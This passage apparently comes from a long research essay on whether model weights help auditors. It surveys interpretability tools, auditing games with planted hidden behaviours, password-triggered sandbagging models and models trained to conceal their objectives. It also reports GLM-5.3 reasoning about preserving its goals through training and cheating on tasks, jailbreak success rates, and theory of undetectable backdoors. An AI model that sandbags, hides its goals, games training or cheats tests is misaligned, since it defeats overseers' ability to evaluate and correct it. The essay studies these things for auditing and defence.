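Longer training may not fix the errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased, and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether readouts reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up. Results on all their tests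 improved early in training, but some later got worse. They also reduced false claims by extending the method, which originally reads one layer at a time.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after an initial round of preparation. It produces about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of explanation for each activation, so reading a whole transcript this way is impractical if the transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens, which needs less computation, uses averaged gradients to translate activity in the middle of a model into single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients spoil some of its readings and offer an improved version that filters many of these out.

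Using AI to interpret a model removes much of the human labour, but reviewers then have to check the AI as well. They cannot verify its written explanation of an activation the way researchers could check the mathematics of Claude Mythos Preview's attack on AES.

### A more hopeful view of neurons

Many of these tools exist because researchers concluded that individual neurons were too muddled to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers misread the early evidence.

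When Cammarata retrained the image model with ordinary architectural improvements, nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix functions developed them gradually. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

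He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. If these results hold up, reviewers could study a model's own neurons without a substitute network. In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites further evidence from Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

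Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and its percentages preliminary. The percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts, and on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

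Even on his figures, 2 to 4% of these neurons' poles remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so that is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Labeling every neuron would not fully explain the model either, because reviewers would still have to work out how the neurons act together.

### How much understanding a reviewer needs

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything in a model. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully but had found this difficult, and it now puts most of its effort into work that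 could improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons also strengthen the case for white-box access. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more of that reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

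Optimists can fairly reply that partial understanding is often enough. In the case of the Russian replies, the team started with a visible fault, used the readouts to form a theory, and confirmed it by finding the bad training examples, all without needing to understand the rest of the model. Outsiders with only the weights could have formed the same theory, but they could not have searched Anthropic's training data to confirm it.

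Cipher reviewers also understand ciphers only partially, but the AES bound holds for every trail and every key, while the explanation of the Dallas answer covers one prompt. That explanation may suggest how the model handles other capitals, but researchers have to test that. However many prompts they explain, the model could still use a different mechanism on one they haven't tried.

That difference matters most when someone may have planted a weakness. In a 2025 essay, Amodei set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Meeting that goal would help greatly with accidental faults, which nobody designed to escape detection. But an attacker who can test a backdoor against the same public tools would keep changing it until the tools no longer detected it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that their method might fail to describe a backdoor's trigger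 in words, even where other tools could detect it.

Open weights let outsiders check the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished systems for several open models, so other researchers can measure how often the readouts are wrong. But outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results on Claude. As testingthewaters notes, they also can't tell whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to closed models whose architecture is secret.

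## Whether reviewers find more when they have the weights

Interpretability tools help a reviewer only if they reveal problems that ordinary testing would miss. Researchers usually measure this by training a model to misbehave in a specific way and giving it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. The researchers then compare how often the investigators find it with different kinds of access. In most of these comparisons, reading a model's internals has helped less than experimenting freely on the model.

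### Searching for planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models, again in two ways, not to admit to the behaviour when asked. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

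The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used any extra tool the researchers provided, and finished with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess described that behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had | What it could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send messages and instructions, and read the replies | 35.5% |
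| Chat and assisted text completion | Give the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | Make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | Write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | Push the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

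None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. "Assisted" means that a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. User sampling works because a model writing the user's side of a conversation may reproduce the kind of conversation it was trained on. The versions that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how those versions treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. No white-box tool helped it find this behaviour.

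White-box tools did help with one of the easier groups, the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It stayed at about 34% for the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

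Some gains were much larger than these averages. One model was sceptical of regulation only when the regulation concerned AI, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to 8. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each raised it to 15.

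### Why useful evidence went unused

Some tools produced good evidence that did not lead the agent to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent often neglecting its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. Noisy tools also misled the agent. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

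The third difficulty was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked up a pattern related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might overcome all three problems. Haiku is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. So the benchmark probably understates what an expert could learn from the same white-box evidence.

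Extra evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports that drew only on a model's visible behaviour cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence, while those that drew on white-box evidence cited 10.13. When the researchers shuffled the information about which internal evidence was relevant, the reports still cited an average of 9.65 pieces.

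### Control over the input

The best tools in AuditBench count as black-box tools, but they require unusual control over the input. A chat model receives a conversation as one string, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. People who run a model themselves can leave out the markers, or end the string just after the marker that opens the user's turn. A chat website inserts the markers automatically, and many hosted services do not let customers change them.

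Reviewers who download the weights are sure to have this control, while reviewers of a closed model have it only if the developer grants it. The weights may therefore help reviewers more by letting them experiment without restrictions than by giving them something to read.

### Detecting hidden underperformance

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark did not penalise the agent for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both models that sandbagged and models that did not. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. If a model sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

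A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless its prompt began with a password made of otherwise unused symbols. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation.

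The other three models were benign. The red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small model that Cedar imitated, with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

The opposing blue team had three or four members and the weights of all five models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours, but the rules barred it from training the models or computing gradients. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed".

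The blue team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, both of which misled it. Probes for deception, which require white-box access, had given high scores on Cedar across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team could not find a clean way to correct for this, so it did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question, then measured their scores on the test. The team expected an innocent model to gain little from one example, whereas a sandbagging model might recover an ability it already had. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team caught it. The team also dropped its suspicion of one innocent model but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. It finished with two right out of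 five, when guessing would have given two or three.

The method was better than that score suggests. The team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The method also produced false alarms. An innocent model gained 10 points on a science test after seeing one example, so the team remained suspicious of it.

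In this game, the weights helped mainly because the team could change them. Training on a correct answer restored the hidden ability whether or not anyone understood how the model had suppressed it. A hosted training service could allow the same thing. The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team was not allowed to train its models to defeat white-box detectors, which a malicious developer could do.

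### The same auditor with and without weights

The most direct comparison involves much smaller networks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients to predict whether someone with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. They gave some of the networks a planted relationship with no medical basis, such as a risk of death that rises once a made-up laboratory value passes 6. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work out what each network had learned.

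When Astra could write and run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 27 runs where it had both the weights and the network's predictions, and in all 12 where it had only the predictions. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. When Astra had the weights printed in its prompt but could not run calculations, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable on networks with 3,457.

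The largest of these networks had 38,401 weights and 20 inputs. A program can vary each input across its whole range and record what happens, so the weights add little. The result may not carry over to language models, which accept far too many prompts to test this way.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied when internal evidence adds to what a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, others to explain them falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain them. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

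When the models' explanations of their own behavior were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that use gradients to estimate how much each fact matters improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, did not reliably help.

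Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise an investigator's accuracy by at most √(I/2), if the investigator makes the best possible use of the evidence. I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, once the investigator has seen the ten decisions and the explanation. If those already reveal the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. White-box access can therefore help most when the model's explanation is misleading, which is also when reviewers have the most reason to worry.

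### How realistic the planted behaviours are

The weak results for white-box tools may partly reflect how researchers plant behaviours. Training a model on one narrow task can damage its other abilities, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs of this in 80 of the Pando models. These models scored about 86% as well as the original model on a test of conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, the logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule in the models that regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that experiments on damaged models can make a tool look worse than it is.

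They also planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in a model that answers medical questions, and an AI investigator examined 163 versions. All three white-box tools helped the investigator with versions that chose lower doses for Asian patients. Honesty steering made its conclusions worse for versions that chose more aggressive treatment for young patients. Black-box investigation worked best on versions that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

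Reading activations did clearly help when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method that turns activations into text. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit biases in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Its training data included a fictional Oxford study that described 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model had learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits exploited known biases.

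Anthropic reports that the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the text readouts and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a readout that linked it to reward-model bias. The readouts mainly helped the auditor connect odd habits it could already see in the outputs, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

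Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human researchers succeeded in an earlier Anthropic game with a similar hidden objective. The teams differed in their access to both the training data and the model, so the result does not isolate the value of the weights.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behaviour that had arisen in ordinary training. In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 answered in 26 of 30 attempts that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

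The researchers collected many such experiments and, for each one, gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt. The model had to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, text readouts or sparse autoencoders, although the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviours. The readouts usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

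The test was demanding because the predictor could read activations but could not change them or the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that make such changes because these tools could have given away the answer. In practice, a reviewer who suspects that a parameter name causes an error can rename the parameter and run the model again. A complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars and needs only black-box access.

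### What outsiders have found in released models

Supporters of open weights expect outsiders to find faults in released models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that researchers can audit an open model for biases, check its developer's claims, and test it with the same tools that real attackers would use. Z.ai helped write the framework, and its open model GLM-5.3 received several outside evaluations in the autumn of 2026.

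One of the most surprising findings came from reading what a model wrote. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, were reviewing transcripts of standard tests at the safety organisation Apollo Research when they noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce its actions and so change how later models behaved. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to keep them by behaving well during training. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

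This discovery required the model's written reasoning but not its weights. Open release still helped, because companies can hide or summarise the reasoning of a closed model. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators need to study this behaviour throughout training, which they cannot do with only the final weights. OpenAI found the same kind of reasoning in one of its unreleased models during training, when outsiders could not have examined it.

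Other groups tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had violated instructions and cheated to reach correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Evaluators can observe all of this by giving a model tasks and recording what it does.

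The same is true of a joint government assessment of Kimi K3 by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Copying the Brakes*, by the blogger just a tourist, summarises the results. In tests on 41 real weaknesses in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on 20. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company's network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks.

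All of these findings rest on what the models wrote or did. Outsiders who needed the weights, such as Cammarata in his work on Kimi K3's neurons, were studying how a model works rather than reporting a particular fault. This does not prove that white-box methods are poor at finding faults. Behavioural tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, so evaluators would probably publish their results first even if both methods worked equally well.

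### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour when the search method has a higher success rate. Suppose half the models in a collection have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator finds it 22% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. The 22% figure is the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models. If the investigator finds nothing in a model, the chance that it has a hidden behaviour falls only from 50% to 44%. With an 87% success rate, which assisted text completion achieved on the easiest group, the chance falls to 12%.

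Nobody knows which rate applies to a newly released model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a planted behaviour may change only a small and readable part of a model, which would make it easier to find than a behaviour that arose gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained its models to escape detection, so faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. Investigators in these experiments also knew what kind of problem to look for.

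That knowledge made a large difference in the sandbagging game. Cedar underperformed on so many tasks that training it on one often improved its results on others. Oak hid only its hacking ability, and training it on other tasks did not reveal this. To catch a model like Oak, a reviewer has to guess which ability is hidden before choosing a training example.

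## What theory says about programs that can be held but not understood

Reviewers had every weight of models like Oak, but they could catch one only by guessing which ability it was hiding. Cryptographers deliberately write programs that put readers in this position. For example, a program that checks passwords can store only the password's fingerprint, which a hash function produces, and compare it with the fingerprint of whatever the user types. Someone with the program's full text can follow every step and explain what each line is for. But the only known way for them to find a strong password is to guess repeatedly, as someone who could only run the program would.

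### Obfuscation

An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same thing but nobody can understand them. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined the strongest form of this goal in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper. An obfuscated program is a "virtual black box" if people who have its text can efficiently compute only what they could also efficiently compute by running it and looking at its outputs. "Efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

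"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proved that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal no more than running the program does. The proof uses a pair of programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. The first program outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both can feed the first program to the second and get a 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. This reveals that the first program sometimes outputs something other than 0. Someone who can only run the programs has no code to feed in, and would have to guess one of the secrets to find this out, which nobody could realistically do.

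For programs like these, white-box access always reveals more than black-box access. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and it leaves open how much an obfuscator can hide in other programs. They also proposed weaker goals, including what is now called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody who has an obfuscated version of one can efficiently tell which of the two it came from. For example, if one program calculates (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, a reader of the obfuscated code can't work out which formula the programmer used. The method hides whatever distinguishes one way of writing a program from another, including much of what Daemen and Rijmen explained about AES.

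In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. Their construction remains theoretical. In a 2017 test of an earlier design, a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 grew to 11.6 gigabytes. An obfuscated version of AES would have filled about 18 million gigabytes and taken about 272 years to run once. The constructions with the best-studied assumptions would fail against an attacker with a quantum computer. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call the existence of a quantum-resistant version the main open question in the field. All current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of them.

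### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but this will miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company might keep a secret way to change the model's decisions and sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, such as a few cents on the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether the bank could discover this by inspecting every weight.

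The definitions of an undetectable backdoor compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces both a model and a secret key. The key's owner can take any input and find a nearly identical one that receives a different answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm, given a model's complete description, can tell which procedure produced it.

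Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. Their white-box results cover only two small classes of model, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. Random Fourier Features models pass their inputs through waves of random frequencies, while the other class uses ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The white-box guarantee holds even if someone inspecting the model also sees the training data and the random numbers the trainer used.

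Each white-box proof assumes that a certain search problem has no efficient solution. The proof for Random Fourier Features assumes this about continuous learning with errors, the problem of detecting a faint repeating pattern along one hidden direction in a cloud of random points with many dimensions. An efficient solution would also solve long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The ReLU proof assumes it about sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates and along which the points are slightly more spread out.

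Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems support this for any reviewer who can only query the model. If the reviewer also has the weights, the theorems support it only for the two shallow classes of model, which don't include language models with dozens of trained layers.

The result for Random Fourier Features also has a gap, because the 2022 proof shows that nobody can detect the backdoor but not that its owner gains anything from it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. An outsider without the key can efficiently find even more effective alterations to the inputs. Applicants could still fool the bank's model, but the company would have no special power to sell.

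### A result for deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues closed this gap for a class of networks that can have many layers. The networks must meet three conditions:

1. The first layer consists of fixed random weights and reduces n input values to a much smaller number, m.
2. The later layers can neither greatly magnify a small difference between two inputs nor nearly erase a large one.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

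Here the secret lets its owner take any input and produce another that the network maps to almost exactly the same output. A system that matches images might then treat two different pictures as the same. The owner cannot use the secret to make the network produce an output of their choice.

The paper measures the strength of a backdoor as the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference for the owner's pairs. If outsiders can get no closer than 0.1 and the owner always gets within 0.0001, the strength is 1,000. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any efficient training method for these networks has a backdoored version with a strength of at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

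They also prove that the backdoor is statistically undetectable, a stronger guarantee than the one from 2022 because it holds even against reviewers with unlimited computing power. The guarantee limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the honest and dishonest procedures' probabilities of producing a model in any given set. If this distance is 0.1 and both procedures are equally likely, even an ideal reviewer with all the weights can tell which procedure was used at most 55% of the time. In the theorem, the distance is at most about √(m/n).

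Suppose the first layer reduces a million values to 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is then 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁵/β. This guarantee weakens with depth because, with a common default setting, each layer can divide the strength by 100. Twelve such layers would reduce the 10²⁵ to roughly ten.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested a single layer that reduces 100 values to 10. The planted pair's outputs differed by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms that searched without the secret got the difference down only to 0.03. The theorem does not fully cover backdoors this strong, since a reviewer with unlimited computing power might detect them. The authors think it plausible that no efficient method could detect them.

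Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. The only difference is that nobody knows the pairs. Similarly, a secret number relating the official points in Dual_EC_DRBG had to exist, whether or not anyone knew it. Reviewers who study the weights are trying to find out what the trainer knows, and the weights contain little evidence of this.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training changes their first layer too. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result by Kalavasis and others that covers some language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation and is far from practical. Even the honest models in that result must contain obfuscated circuits, which no developer would include without a special reason.

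### The November 2026 attack on lattices

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that nobody expected neural networks to break any standardised cryptographic system. Four months later, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had found a much faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The attack might seem to undermine the backdoor theorems, since most of them assume that lattice problems are hard.

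The attack applies to structured lattices, which have algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient but that attackers can exploit. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that two structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. LWE stands for "learning with errors", the task of solving a set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, when n is 1,000, the quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

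The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the findings before their release. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would take vastly more computation against the current NIST standards than the best earlier attacks, although the panel expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems.

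The backdoor theorems use lattice problems without this algebraic structure, so the attack does not appear to affect them. The draft title Aaronson gives for Anthropic's paper also includes "integral lattices", so the attack is not confined to Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. But CIRG treats the lack of progress on unstructured systems as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The 2022 result for ReLU networks relies on sparse PCA, which is not a lattice problem.

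A future attack on unstructured lattices would also leave the 2026 theorem's undetectability result intact, because its proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard. The lattice assumption supports only the claim that outsiders cannot find equally good pairs of inputs themselves. If that claim failed, outsiders could exploit the network too, but they still couldn't tell whether its trainer had been dishonest.

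### When a defender with the full description can win

Since reviewers may be unable to tell whether a model has a backdoor, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit organisation, asked an easier question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees one particular input and must decide whether it is the trigger. They define success through a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

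1. The attacker chooses a function f from an agreed class, along with a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share, ε, of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

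In the game, the defender knows the function's complete description. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, because otherwise the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence could work. Real attackers can choose the trigger, so a defence that wins the game might still fail in practice.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which measures the class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a rule that approves every loan below some limit can approve or refuse any one amount, depending on the limit. But no such rule can refuse the smaller of two loans and approve the larger, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest failure rate the defender can achieve is roughly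 the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a million games, up to a constant factor.

The defender's winning strategy is to train a replacement for the suspect function. The defender runs the function on random inputs, uses the answers to learn a new function from the same class, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. Random inputs will rarely include the trigger, so the replacement is unlikely to learn the backdoor. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. The same idea works efficiently for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The strategy only requires running the suspect function, so the defender gains nothing from reading its description.

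Reading the program helps when it is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each path. If inputs are evenly distributed, a short path handles a large share of them, so an attacker who changed its answer would change the output for too many inputs. A backdoor therefore has to involve a long path, and the defender can reject a suspect input if it follows an unusually long one. In a tree with 1,000 endings, at most about one random input in a million goes through 30 or more questions, so this test rarely raises a false alarm. It takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no other examples.

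Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. The defence comes close to what advocates of open weights hope reviewers can do with a model. But it depends on the simple structure of trees, and the paper contains few other examples.

A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and circuits can represent any calculation that a computer finishes in a limited time. If secure indistinguishability obfuscation and basic encryption are possible, no single efficient defender can detect backdoors noticeably better than a coin toss in every circuit of moderate size. This holds even if the backdoor affects only one input and the defender is given that input.

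The result extends to neural networks because they can simulate circuits. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − a gives NOT a, and a ReLU unit computing max(0, a + b − 1) gives a AND b. Therefore, no efficient method can protect every network, although one might protect the networks that people train.

### The cost of checking a network

A network's ability to imitate logic gates also makes it hard to prove that the network will never do something. If a network imitates a logical formula, checking whether any input makes it output 1 means checking whether any combination of true and false values makes the formula true. This is called the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case, and finding one would settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a trillion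 for just 40 inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues found a further obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change its answer. They considered a hypothetical training method that always produces robust classifiers. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor with a version of this method, the results are classifiers that the trainer can fool on every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones. If all the robust classifiers passed an efficient test, almost all the backdoored ones would pass it too. Better training methods cannot remove this obstacle unless they also prevent such backdoors.

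These results concern the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often handle large formulas from industry, and Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for 151 small networks. Daemen and Rijmen avoided the problem by choosing a design for AES that made their proof possible. A developer could in principle also choose a network that is easy to verify, but it would probably be less capable.

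### Malicious trainers and ordinary training

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary language model cannot be understood. The backdoor theorems prove only that someone can deliberately hide a secret in a model. Developers who train a model in the usual way have no reason to hide one, and training does not do so by accident. The network that adds numbers as angles shows that trained weights can be understood.

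Christiano and colleagues share this view. They studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because its calculations are hard to follow. The theorems can't be used to estimate how often that happens, and the best evidence so far comes from interpretability experiments.

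The results matter more to a customer who distrusts the trainer. A reviewer who finds nothing in the weights cannot give that customer a general guarantee, and better tools may not change that. The success rates from AuditBench and similar experiments may not apply to a trainer who uses cryptography to avoid detection.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

Users may be able to protect themselves from a backdoor in a model without knowing whether it has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

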